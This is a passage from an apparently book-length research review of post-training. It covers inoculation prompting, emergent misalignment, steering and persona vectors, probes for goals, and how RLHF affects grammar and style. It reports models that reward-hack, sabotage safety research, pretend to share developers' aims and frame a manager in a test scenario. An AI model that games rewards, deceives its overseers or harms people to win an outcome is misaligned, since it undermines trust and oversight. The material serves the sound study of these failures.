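In October 2025, Tan and colleagues published a method for doing this, and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues independently published the same method in *Inoculation Prompting*. A developer starts with answers that show both something worth learning and something unwanted. She adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted part, then trains the model on the unchanged answers. She leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

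Tan and colleagues first tried this with school mathematics problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. They trained three copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on these answers with different instructions, then gave each copy ordinary requests and a neutral instruction to be concise.

| Instruction during training | Later answers in English capitals | Later answers in uncapitalised Spanish |
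|---|---|---|
| Be a helpful assistant | 2% | 0% |
| Always respond in Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Always write in capitals | 0% | 96% |

The first copy learned both traits together, so it rarely showed either alone. The other two mostly learned the trait that their instruction had not mentioned, although no example showed that trait on its own. The result depends somewhat on the test, since the 75 per cent figure fell to 35 per cent when the prompt did not ask for concise answers.

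The same group then trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, reward hacking or unpopular tastes with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". In all three cases, using the instruction during training greatly reduced emergent misalignment when the model was later tested without it. The models still wrote insecure code, cheated on simple tasks and expressed unpopular tastes. They wrote insecure code without being asked, so they had kept at least a habit of doing so, not just the skill. They had mostly lost the tendency to be malicious about other things, possibly because the instruction described malice and did not mention code.

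Wichers and colleagues measured a useful skill and an unwanted trait in each of four tasks.

| Task and model | Skill | Unwanted trait | Effect of the instructions that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python problems (Qwen 2) | Correct programs | Programs that pass only the test shown | More correct programs, less cheating |
| Restaurant reviews (Llama 3) | Judging how positive a review is | Rating reviews higher for mentioning ambience | The best one recovered most of the lost accuracy |
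| Greatest common divisors (Gemma) | Correct answers | Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | Less agreement, usually with slightly fewer correct answers |
| Replies to Reddit posts (Qwen 2) | Persuasiveness | Harassment | Less harassment, slightly more persuasiveness |

In the first task, every training example was a cheat. Even so, with two of the four instructions, the model solved more problems correctly than it had before training. Wichers and colleagues think it learned from the examples how to follow a request and use Python syntax, without learning to cheat.

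The wording of the instruction matters, however. In the mathematics task, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" instead of "Behave". Instructions to praise the user reduced praise, but most did not reduce agreement with wrong answers. A developer therefore has to know in advance which unwanted trait the examples contain and describe it well.

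### How an instruction could prevent a trait

Tan and colleagues propose that a model learns less from behaviour it already expects. If every demonstration has a feature to which the model gives probability *p*, training pushes the feature's logit (see the first section) up by 1 − *p*. For example, suppose a model would answer in Spanish 1 per cent of the time without an instruction and 95 per cent of the time with one. The instruction reduces the push towards Spanish from 0.99 to 0.05. If the model would use capitals 1 per cent of the time with or without the instruction, the push towards capitals stays at 0.99.

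*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) extends this reasoning to preference training. Suppose the preference data favours flattery in 80 per cent of answers, while the starting model flatters 5 per cent of the time normally and 60 per cent when told to flatter. With β at 0.5, the earlier formula for recovering rewards from probabilities gives a flattering answer a reward about 2.2 higher than a frank one. When the training prompts include the instruction to flatter, the difference is only about 0.5, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general tendencies.

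In an experiment on this mechanism, Tan and colleagues taught Qwen to speak German when told it was Alice and Spanish when told it was Bob. They then trained it on German answers with the instruction "You are Alice", and it still spoke Spanish as Bob. When they used a neutral instruction in this second round instead, it began speaking German as Bob too. The same happened with the Alice instruction in a copy that had skipped the first round, so the instruction prevented the spread of German only if the model had already learned to associate Alice with German.

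Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that brought out more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally gave better protection, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. The fifth case is hard to reconcile with the theory because none of the instructions made the untrained Qwen 2 model cheat on Python problems, yet they still reduced the cheating it learned. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* suggests another mechanism, in which the model quickly learns during training to link the behaviour to the instruction. That could explain the Qwen 2 result, since the instruction would not need to have any effect before training.

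In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) tested these explanations by training Qwen2.5-7B on answers from an "evil" character. An automated judge gave the resulting model about 92 out of 100 for evil. When they drew the training instructions from a set of three that asked for evil, the score was about 32. Neutral instructions and random sentences left at least 95 per cent of the effect, so an arbitrary cue is not enough to reduce it much.

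The evil instructions also made the training answers easier for the model to predict, as Tan and colleagues' explanation requires, and reduced the part of the training signal that pushed it towards evil to nearly zero. However, removing that part directly did not undo the protection, so other effects must also contribute.

### Reward hacking in Anthropic's training environments

All these experiments trained models on demonstrations. When a model instead learns from rewards on its own answers, an instruction to cheat should at first make it learn to cheat faster, because rewards do little to reinforce a behaviour that the model rarely tries. If the instruction prevents emergent misalignment in this setting, it probably does so by changing which other traits the model learns along with cheating.

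The test closest to real practice is a November 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. According to Dubiński and colleagues and to Jose and Stastny's *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), the researchers used reinforcement learning to train models on exploitable coding environments from Anthropic's production training. Models that learned to exploit these environments also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' aims. When the training instructions presented cheating as acceptable, the models still learned to cheat, but misalignment was 75 to 90 per cent lower. Anthropic has since begun using this method to train Claude.

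The company also tried ordinary preference training on models that had already learned to cheat. Misalignment disappeared in tests that resembled chat, but up to 70 per cent of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent, using tools to carry out a task. Inoculation seems more promising because it changes what the model learns in the first place.

Jose and Stastny reproduced the main result with Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so the model had to cheat to earn the reward. They then tested it in several scenarios, including one where it was a trading assistant at a firm whose board would expand the AI's role if one more human manager broke securities rules, and the model could frame somebody. Models that had learned to cheat became more misaligned overall. Models trained with inoculation also cheated, but scored about the same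 on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat. The result may depend on the setting, since Golechha and colleagues (2026) found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models they tested.

Jose and Stastny then tried to teach the same excuse in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model came to speak well of reward hacking and defended it in debates. But after learning to cheat, it was more misaligned than a model that had never read the documents. Its average score on ten measures of misalignment ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. So asking a model whether it considers a behaviour acceptable is a poor way to find out which traits will accompany that behaviour after training.

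### Whether a cue brings the trait back

A serious objection to inoculation is that it may only tie a trait to a cue. Dubiński and colleagues found this even with the legitimate-purpose control. GPT-4.1 trained on that data gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user said they were preparing class materials and that the request was for legitimate purposes. For GPT-4o, the figure in the same test was only 0.3 per cent.

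Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that fitted Adolf Hitler's biography without naming him, such as Wagner for a favourite composer. When asked its name in the format used in the examples, the model called itself Hitler in 31 per cent of replies. The researchers then trained ten new copies with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Seven of these copies called themselves Hitler nearly every time with the instruction, but at most 1 per cent of the time without it. They also did so fairly often when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

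A network that plays Hitler when asked for an unexpected character could just be using a skill, as it does when it writes a villain's lines. If it plays him after being told not to adopt such characters, that looks more like a habit triggered by familiar words. Such habits can also arise without inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of them for poisoned fish dishes. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, but never to someone bored on a road trip.

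Some evidence suggests that cues are only part of the explanation. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that a strong inoculating instruction cut emergent misalignment in three models from about 7 per cent to 0.3 per cent or less. Instructions that asked for the trait reduced misalignment more than placebo instructions did, and some of the protection remained when the instruction was present in the test. If training had only made the trait depend on the instruction's presence, restoring the instruction should have brought the trait back in full. But Grant and colleagues also found that most of the evil remaining after inoculation disappeared when they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. The remaining evil therefore depended partly on the training context.

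Cues may also matter less in training like Anthropic's, where a model learns from its own answers and reasons before giving them. Dubiński and colleagues tested both conditions by training models on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. With the inoculating instruction restored, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6 per cent of the time if it had learned from its own wrong answers, and 21.6 per cent if it had learned from another model's. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate dropped from 18.4 to 3.1 per cent when the training data included written reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues did not train models by reward, and Anthropic tested its models without the training instruction, so neither study shows how well inoculation works when such cues are present after training by reward.

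Several groups are trying to remove the cues. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) replaced some of the unwanted answers that followed the instruction with clean ones, which made the instruction less likely to bring the trait back. *Sealing conditional misalignment in inoculation prompting* proposes training a model to answer prompts that contain the cue as it would without it. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) ties the trait to an invented label that users cannot type. This could suit a developer who wants to reserve a risky skill, such as knowledge of cyberattacks, for trusted users.

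*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts brought a suppressed behaviour back more strongly when they produced internal activity similar to that of the training context. This similarity predicted the behaviour's return better than similarity of wording did. A developer who blocks only prompts worded like the training instruction could therefore miss others that have the same effect.

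### What happens to the skill

Inoculation can also suppress behaviour that the developer wants to keep. To measure this, Grant and colleagues put their evil training answers in capital letters, a harmless habit that the instructions did not mention. The model later wrote 99.4 per cent of its text in capitals without inoculation, and 54.8 per cent with the set of three instructions. A single fixed instruction prevented almost all the evil behaviour but also stopped the model from learning to write in capitals. A developer who inoculated a model against flattery might likewise lose some of the warmth that appeared in the same training answers.

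Inoculation usually does less harm on tests of useful skills. Tan and colleagues found that inoculated models did about as well as other models trained on insecure code on two general tests of knowledge. Wichers and colleagues also tried their instructions on data without the unwanted trait and found no significant loss on the tasks themselves. In the Reddit task, however, inoculation made the model worse at following instructions in general. Inoculation also made two of six models more likely to comply when asked for the unwanted behaviour.

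### Whether the missing trait was a want

Even a perfect result would show only that a tendency had changed. The eight questions used to detect emergent misalignment are mostly requests for opinions and advice, and a model could give sinister answers out of habit without trying to harm anyone. The trading-assistant scenario is closer to a test of motive, because framing a manager is a means to an outcome. But the scenario supplies both the means and the outcome, and a model might frame the manager because that is what an AI in such a story would do.

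A devaluation test could use the same scenario. Researchers could tell the model that the board has already approved the expansion and see whether it still frames the manager. If its motive was to get the expansion, it would no longer have a reason to, but a model repeating a familiar story about a scheming AI might do it anyway.

Researchers could run a similar test on the two models trained on insecure code by giving both a tool that detects and repairs the flaw they usually write. If the model trained without an explanation for the code wanted to harm users, it might look for a flaw the tool would miss. The model trained on legitimate requests for the same code would serve as a comparison, because it did not become malicious in general. If both kept writing the usual flaw, that would suggest that each had learned a habit, and something other than a desire to harm would have to explain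 the first model's malicious answers.

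## Whether skills and wants can be told apart inside the network

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a programming error that led a language model to learn the opposite of what people had asked for, though it still wrote natural English. A team was training GPT-2, a model with 774 million weights, to continue text in ways that human raters liked, such as with a positive tone. A code change flipped the sign of the reward, so training favoured whatever the raters would like least. The raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote only that. The team was asleep and noticed the error only after training had finished.

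According to OpenAI, the text stayed natural because the bug that flipped the reward also flipped the sign of the KL penalty for drifting from the starting model. Flipping the reward alone would usually produce incoherent text, so the accident doesn't show that fluency sits in a part of the network that the reward cannot reach. OpenAI's account doesn't include the code, but the penalty's sign may have been flipped twice, so that the flips cancelled out. Flipping the whole training objective, reward − β × drift, gives −reward + β × drift, which would reward the model for writing gibberish. Flipping the penalty again gives −reward − β × drift, so the penalty works as usual and only the raters' preferences are reversed.

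Suppose β is 0.5 and the starting model gives a cheerful sentence a probability of 0.1, a nasty one 0.01 and a garbled version of the nasty one 0.00001. The cheerful sentence has a reward of 1 and the other two have −1. With the reward reversed, the best policy makes the nasty sentence about 5.5 times as likely as the cheerful one, but the garbled version is still a thousand times less likely than the nasty one, as it was in the starting model.

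Training can therefore reverse the content of a model's writing without harming its grammar, if something protects the grammar. The accident doesn't show that content and grammar depend on different parts of the network. It also doesn't show that GPT-2 wanted to offend anyone, because a habit of writing explicit sentences would have earned the same scores. To answer these questions, researchers have to look inside a finished network and change its activity while it runs.

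### What would count as finding a want

A network's internal activity consists of the numbers it computes between input and output. For each token, a language model passes a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, from layer to layer, and each layer adds to those numbers. Researchers often find that a property of the text, such as whether a statement is true, corresponds to a direction in the residual stream, meaning a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the list.

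A network with a want, in the sense used here, should represent an outcome and compare possible actions by how well they would achieve it. Changing that representation should redirect the network's behaviour without reducing its competence.

A car's navigation device similarly stores a destination and compares routes by how quickly they get there. Changing the destination produces different but equally good directions, while corrupting the map makes the directions worse wherever the driver is going. The list of turns that one of Yudkowsky and Soares's drivers had memorised has no destination to change, so sending her somewhere else would mean teaching her a new list.

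Editing a want should be like changing the destination in a navigation system, while damaging a skill should be like corrupting its map. A habit is closer to a fixed list of turns. For example, if an assistant wants the panicking user to feel calm, raising its internal estimate of how much a walk would help should make it recommend a walk, in sentences as clear as before. Researchers need to check the clarity as well as the recommendation, because an edit that only damages the network will also change what it does.

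### Moving the cheese in a maze

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) reports an early version of this test, from a project that Turner supervised. The team studied a network with 3.5 million weights. Langosco and colleagues, who also trained the CoinRun player, had trained it to find cheese in mazes, with the cheese always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right.

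Mini and colleagues studied about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner forked. The network reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. Using three distances, including that from the fork to the cheese, they could predict its choice with 82.4 per cent accuracy. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese mattered even after they controlled for the number of steps, though it should make little difference to an agent that wants cheese and has to walk round the walls to get it. The sight of nearby cheese therefore seems to have partly triggered the pursuit, as it would in a habit.

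About halfway through the network, its activity consists of 128 grids of numbers, called channels. In eleven of them, high numbers marked the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced the numbers in these eleven channels with those the same channels held in another maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affected behaviour mainly, though not entirely, through the position of the cheese.

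They then set one of the 32,768 numbers at this stage to a high value. The network often went to the corresponding part of the maze instead of to the real cheese. It still found paths between the walls, so it had kept its skill at mazes. But they could not send it to some squares, and their control weakened with distance from the usual route to the top right. Editing all eleven channels worked slightly better than editing one. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either, so the network must have had other ways of tracking its location.

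The edit redirected the network without destroying its competence, but it may have changed a belief rather than a want. Someone who misremembers where he left his keys looks in a different place but wants them as much as before. A network that simply headed for whatever the channels mark would also follow the edit. Mini and colleagues did not show that the network compares possible routes by where they lead, which the criterion also requires.

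Another of their edits came closer to changing how much the cheese mattered. They recorded the network's activity with and without cheese in the maze and subtracted the difference, which made the network much less likely to head for the cheese. However, this often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, which would again be a change of belief. They also built a vector for the top right corner. Adding it made the network go further into the corner, and both edits had an effect when made together. This is some evidence that seeking cheese and seeking the corner depend on partly separate activity.

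### Steering a model's character

Chen and colleagues published a similar method for language models in 2025, using what they called persona vectors. Lambert points out that the method can start from nothing more than a description of a trait in ordinary language. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, describe the steps. For a trait such as evil, the researchers write five pairs of system prompts, one in each pair to bring out the trait and the other to suppress it. The model answers 20 questions under each prompt, which gives 200 answers. The researchers average its activity over the answers from each side and take the difference:

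persona vector = average activity with the trait − average activity without it.

To steer the model, they add a multiple of this vector to its activity as it writes:

new activity = old activity + α × persona vector.

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it.

Izawa and colleagues tested steering vectors for six traits, including evil, sycophancy and humour, on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. An automated judge scored each answer for the trait and for coherence. Strong steering made the text incoherent, and amplifying a trait did so at lower strengths than suppressing it. Yet scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, changed by at most 0.5 per cent for every trait except hallucination, even at strengths where the model could no longer write coherently. An edit can therefore ruin one kind of competence while leaving another intact, and a researcher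 who checked only the exam would wrongly conclude that the edit had changed only the model's character.

Other studies found that steering can also lower exam scores or coherence. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that one method largely preserved the abilities of Llama-3.3-70B when steering for compassion, but lowered its MMLU score by 16 points when steering for honesty, because it altered neutral text that needed no correction. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), steering an 8-billion-weight Llama model towards an "educational" manner cut its accuracy from 66.1 to 24.7 per cent. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found an average coherence score of 49.3 with steering, compared with about 88 when the researchers asked for the trait in a prompt.

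These losses do not necessarily mean that a trait and a skill share the same machinery, since the edits may have been cruder than necessary. In each model, Izawa and colleagues traced much of the steering effect to three attention heads in a single layer. Attention heads are small components that carry information from one token to another. Editing only those heads, rather than the whole residual stream, strengthened a trait with much less damage to coherence, so the trait and the ability to write coherently were easier to separate than the broader edits had suggested.

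However, Izawa and colleagues call these components "style modulation heads" because they mainly affect style and have little effect on facts or instruction following. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) likewise found that the easiest traits to steer tend to affect the style or structure of a whole answer. Bullet points and a formal tone were among the ten most effective in both models tested. A kindness vector might therefore encode sympathetic phrases but no concern for how the user ends up. To check, researchers could add the vector while the model talks to someone who has said that such phrases make her panic worse. If the model uses more of them, the vector encodes a style, but if it drops them and tries something else, the vector may be connected to an aim.

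A vector's name can also be misleading. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) tested five vectors for agent traits such as persistence. All five mainly made the model act more on its own and defer less to the user. The persistence vector shifted measured autonomy by 1.29 standard deviations but measured persistence by only 0.52.

Adding a vector, even an accurately named one, can give a model a tendency it did not have before. If someone adds a vector for evil to a harmless assistant and it starts making threats, the experiment shows that the network can write threats. Subtracting a vector gives better evidence about existing tendencies. If this stops a behaviour the model already showed and leaves the rest of its behaviour unchanged, the vector was probably contributing to that behaviour.

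### Knowing how to reason and when

Steering can also show whether a network has a skill it rarely uses. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) compared base models with thinking models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They argue that base models can already perform the individual steps of this reasoning, and that later training mostly teaches a model when to take each step.

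Researchers collected 430,122 sentences of reasoning from thinking models and used an algorithm to group them by the kind of step in each, such as checking a result, abandoning an approach or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they searched for a vector that would make the base model write that kind of sentence. They also made one general vector to capture what the reasoning had in common.

Venhoff and colleagues then built hybrids, in which the base model generates the solution while a thinking model processes the same text. A classifier uses the thinking model's activity to identify the step that should come next, and a program adds the vector for that step to the base model's activity. The base model's weights never change. In the most successful hybrid, the base model was Qwen2.5-32B and the thinking model was QwQ-32B, which its developers had trained by reward on tasks that a program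 could check. They tested this hybrid on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and then removed or randomised parts of the hybrid.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 63.4% |
| Base model with only the general vector | 76.8% |
| General vector plus random vectors in place of the steps | 77.2% |
| General vector plus steps chosen at random | 77.8% |
| Full hybrid | 84.4% |
| Thinking model | 86.4% |

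The full hybrid gained 21 of the 23 points that separated the base model from the thinking model, although the program steered only about 12 per cent of the tokens. But the general vector alone gained 13.4 points. Venhoff and colleagues found that this vector captures style and structure, such as fuller and more instructive explanations. Choosing the right step at the right moment added 6.6 points over choosing at random, which is less than a third of the hybrid's improvement.

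Other pairs of models did less well, and on the same problems a hybrid based on Llama-3.1-8B closed only 3.5 per cent of the gap. The thinking model also contributes more than timing, because the hybrid tries each vector at several strengths and keeps the token to which the thinking model assigns the highest probability. The results are good evidence that a large base model can do much of this reasoning with help, but weaker evidence that training teaches it little except when to reason.

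Ward, Lin and colleagues, in *Reasoning finetuning repurposes latent representations*, found a case that fits this view less well. They used a base model's activity to calculate a vector for backtracking, in which a model stops and reconsiders. Adding the vector made the corresponding reasoning model backtrack, but not the base model. The direction already existed in the base model, but later training seems to have given it a new use, rather than only teaching the model when to use a behaviour it already had.

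Knowing when to take a step doesn't have to involve a want. A thinking model might recheck its work because it expects rechecking to lead to the right answer, or because a surprising result triggers the word "wait". The hybrid's classifier only matches the thinking model's current activity to a kind of step, without comparing where different steps would lead. That was enough to bring the hybrid close to the thinking model, but the thinking model may have made such comparisons before the classifier read its activity.

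Knowing when to use a technique can also be part of a skill. A carpenter who owns a spirit level but never thinks to use it on a crooked shelf has not fully learned to put up shelves. To test whether a thinking model also checks its work in order to be right, researchers could tell it that a program has already verified every line so far. If being right is its aim, and it believes them, it should check those lines less often. If surprising results trigger the checking, it should check them as often as before.

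### Reading a map from an agent's activity

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, the study in which an agent kept collecting useless keys, also used probes to look for the agent's goal inside the network. The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that read each grid as text and reasoned before every move. The researchers recorded the network's activity just before and after this reasoning. They trained a probe to use some of this activity and a square's coordinates to identify the square as a wall, open space, the agent or the goal.

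A probe made from a small neural network was right about 70 per cent of the time, and 75.7 per cent on 11 by 11 grids. A linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum of the network's activity, managed 39.1 per cent on the same grids, so the map is unlikely to be a simple set of directions in that activity. The map was also blurred, in that the better probe usually labelled the goal square correctly but labelled neighbouring squares as the goal too. Its best prediction was still less than two squares from the goal on average, even on 15 by 15 grids.

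The map that one probe recovered from the agent's activity was 75 per cent accurate before the agent reasoned and 60 per cent accurate afterwards. Another probe's accuracy at predicting the agent's next move rose from 41.5 per cent before reasoning to 66.5 per cent after it, where guessing would give 25. For sequences of five moves or more, the activity before reasoning gave better predictions, but even then the probe got all five moves right only 7.3 per cent of the time. The agent may have used the map to choose a move and then retained mainly the move.

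The researchers also used the decoded maps to examine the agent's mistakes. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded one, which suggests that the agent was still heading for the goal and that many of its errors came from an inaccurate internal map. Some of this agreement may be chance, because it was highest, at 88.4 per cent, on fairly open grids, where several moves are often equally good. At every grid size, the agent's moves also fitted the real grid better than they fitted the decoded one, so the probe had not recovered exactly what the agent was using.

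A probe can also find information that the network never uses. A doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of her hand, but the hand does not use this information to grip a pencil. To test whether the agent used its map, the researchers replaced some of its activity with its activity on a grid where the goal or the agent was on another square. Doing this in a single layer, at the positions where the probes had read the map, did not change the agent's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced the activity in every layer at once, at the tokens describing the grid or at the token just before the answer.

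Replacing all the activity at the grid's own tokens is much like showing the agent a different grid, so the result is weak evidence about how the agent represents a goal. Replacing the activity just before the answer may change the chosen move directly. In the maze network, by contrast, editing a single number sent the agent to a new place. The language model may spread its goal over many layers, or the probes may have read a copy of the map that didn't affect its moves.

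### A direction for preferences

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for a representation of how favourably a model regards a task, and then tested whether the model uses it. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between two tasks at a time from a pool of 6,000, and gave the tasks the scores that best explained these choices. They then trained a linear probe to predict the scores from the model's activity after it had read a task. In Gemma, the predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87 for new tasks, and at 0.83 for tasks from subjects absent from the probe's training data.

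A probe could predict a model's choices from the topic of each task alone, since a model may tend to choose cookery over tax. Gilg and colleagues therefore changed the model's preferences while keeping the tasks the same. With Gemma in its usual assistant role, the probe scored its activity 4.52 points higher on harmless tasks than on harmful ones. When a prompt told Gemma to be evil, harmful tasks scored 1.15 points higher than harmless ones. A similar probe trained on a separate model's representation of the text did not reverse its ranking. Instructions such as "you adore cheese" also shifted the scores of related tasks in line with the model's new choices.

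They next steered Gemma by adding the probe's direction to its activity at the words describing one task and subtracting it at the words describing the other. Going from the strongest steering against a task to the strongest steering towards it raised Gemma's chance of choosing that task from about 1 to about 99 per cent. A random direction of the same size had no effect. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier account of this project, had reported only a weak effect from steering, so the size of the effect may depend heavily on where and how researchers apply the direction.

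The same vector also controlled choices when Gemma was playing other characters. Across six of them, the average chance of choosing the steered task rose from about 5 to about 95 per cent. In open conversation, the vector appeared to make the evil character more evil. It therefore seems to represent what the current character favours. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of further preferences shared by all the characters, which is some evidence against a single hidden agent behind them with its own wants.

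These experiments meet more of the criterion than the others. Gemma had a representation of how favourable each option was, its choices depended on the difference in favourability, and editing the representation reversed those choices. But each choice was between doing one task and doing another, with no obstacle to either. Gemma would make the same choices if it followed a rule of picking whichever option had more of some internal mark of approval. The representation also separated true statements from false ones, so the mark could be as general as how fitting something would be for the character to say.

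In Zhou and Ackerman's writing competition, models did no better work for the outcomes they had ranked highest. Researchers could build on this by adding the preference vector at the words that describe the charity a sponsor would fund, then having judges compare grant abstracts written with and without the vector. If the vector affects only which option a model picks, the abstracts should be no better with it. If it represents a want, the model should put more work into them, and when the sponsor withdraws, it should look for another way to get the charity funded.

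## What the tests show about grammar, fluency, responsiveness and kindness

The answer that raters preferred for the panicking user was grammatical, fluent, responsive and kind. Researchers have measured how training affects each of these qualities, but few of their tests can distinguish a habit from a motivation. The evidence is clearest for grammar, which behaves like a skill, and least clear for kindness.

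### Grammar

If nearly all of a model's answers are already grammatical, the formula in the first section implies that rewards will barely strengthen its grammar. Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen (2024), in *Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like*, compared three versions of GPT-3: the original, one tuned to follow instructions and one trained on human feedback. They tested subject-verb agreement, judgements of whether sentences are acceptable, and knowledge of events. The version trained on human feedback gave more human-like answers and made more human-like errors, and its uncertainty closely tracked how much people disagreed. Feedback therefore moved the model towards human judgement, which differs from perfect grammar.

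White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, tested newer models on pairs of sentences such as "Victoria finds this book" and "Victoria finds these book". They measured how often a model gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. They also asked the model whether each sentence was acceptable and compared how strongly it leaned towards "yes". Guessing would score 50 per cent on either measure.

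| Model | Probability measure, base | Probability measure, tuned | Yes-or-no measure, base | Yes-or-no measure, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 77.4% | 58.9% | 81.1% | 88.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.3% | 76.4% | 82.7% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 76.6% | 75.2% | 85.9% | 87.2% |

All three tuned models judged grammar better than their base models when asked. On the probability measure, Gemma lost 18.5 points, Qwen lost a little and Llama gained a little. White and Arase suggest that after tuning, the probability of a bare sentence may partly reflect the model's preference for dialogue format, so Gemma's low score need not mean that it lost any knowledge of grammar. The comparison also covers everything developers did after text prediction, so it does not isolate the effect of preference training. Tuning may do some harm in smaller models and other languages. *UrBLiMP* (2025) found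 that three Gemma 3 base models significantly outperformed their tuned versions on Urdu sentence pairs.

Models' accuracy on grammar also falls as the task gets harder, as we would expect of a skill. White and Arase replaced common words with rare ones while keeping the same grammatical contrast. One kind of passive sentence tests whether a model knows which verbs can take an object. For example, a gasman can lug somebody but cannot loll them. On these sentences, the average yes-or-no accuracy of six base models fell from 91.4 per cent with common words to about 76 per cent with very rare ones. Accuracy on subject-verb agreement, which depends on visible endings, mostly held steady. Three native speakers also had more trouble with rare words in the kinds of sentence where the models' accuracy fell.

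Rewards can improve grammar when there is room for improvement. *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* (2026) reports that rewarding small, child-like models for grammatical sentences improved their scores on sentence pairs and the sentences they wrote. Even fluent models can lack related skills. According to *M-GATE* (2026), models that translated competently were near chance at judging whether a sentence was correct, and they missed errors more often than they flagged correct sentences as wrong.

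Models write badly on request, which a model that wanted its sentences to be correct would have some reason to resist. In *How Important is \`Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025), one model imitated a Polish beginner with "Translejt de following lajn". In *SWIM* (2026), Claude imitated weak student essays and made grammatical errors at about the same overall rate as real students, but it made too many spelling and capitalisation errors and used much simpler sentences. Models trained to simulate students had more realistic sentence structure but made too few errors. By the deliberate-mistake test, errors made on request do not count against a model's grammar. The trained models may have made too few errors out of habit, or because they lack the separate skill of making convincing mistakes.

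Models also correct other people's spelling unasked. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) gave 15 systems images of documents with the inner letters of some words scrambled, and asked for the text. Many of the systems that contain a language model restored the original words without flagging the change, for example turning "prbolem" into "problem". Gemini 3 Flash restored none of the scrambled words, Qwen3.5-4B restored 27 per cent, and olmOCR-2-7B, a model specialised for reading documents, restored 59 per cent. Two traditional text-recognition programs, which have no language model, restored none.

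Qwen3-VL-4B's spelling corrections probably don't come from an urge to correct people. Lee and colleagues found that the model rewrote a misspelt word only when its internal representation of that word stayed close to that of the correct one. It rewrote up to 10 per cent of words with four to six letters and none with eight or more. The model seems to have read the short words as if they were correct. If so, the corrections come from skill at predicting text, which the model applies out of habit even when the reader needs the misspellings, for example to examine a forged letter.

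### Length and style

Preference training has a more visible effect on style. In *Beyond “Just Style”*, Lambert compares explanations of RLHF written by two versions of the 70-billion-weight Tülu 3 model. The version trained on demonstrations wrote four plain paragraphs. The version with preference training gave similar information but added five numbered points, bold labels, and lists of applications and challenges, even though its training method included a control for length. Lambert thinks models become wordier because raters who read quickly find longer answers more thorough or trustworthy.

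A slight preference among raters can have a large effect. Developers commonly train reward models so that σ(reward difference) matches the share of raters who prefer one answer to the other. If 55 per cent of raters prefer an answer with a certain phrase to the same answer without it, the difference in reward is about 0.2. The best policy under a KL penalty then multiplies the odds of using the phrase by e^(0.2/β). With a weak penalty, β = 0.05, the odds rise by a factor of about 55, which would take a phrase from 5 per cent of answers to 74 per cent. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) proposes this kind of amplification as one reason antithesis has become so common in research papers. In one of its tests, reward models score answers that differ only in whether they contain antithesis.

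Length can account for much of what training seems to achieve. In a 2024 study by Singhal and colleagues, described in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a reward based only on length reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over training on demonstrations. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary training by reward doubled Qwen3-8B's average answer on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A reward adjusted for length raised the model's score on the same benchmark from 77.2 to 92.8 with answers averaging 1,178 tokens, so most of the text added by ordinary training was unnecessary for a high score.

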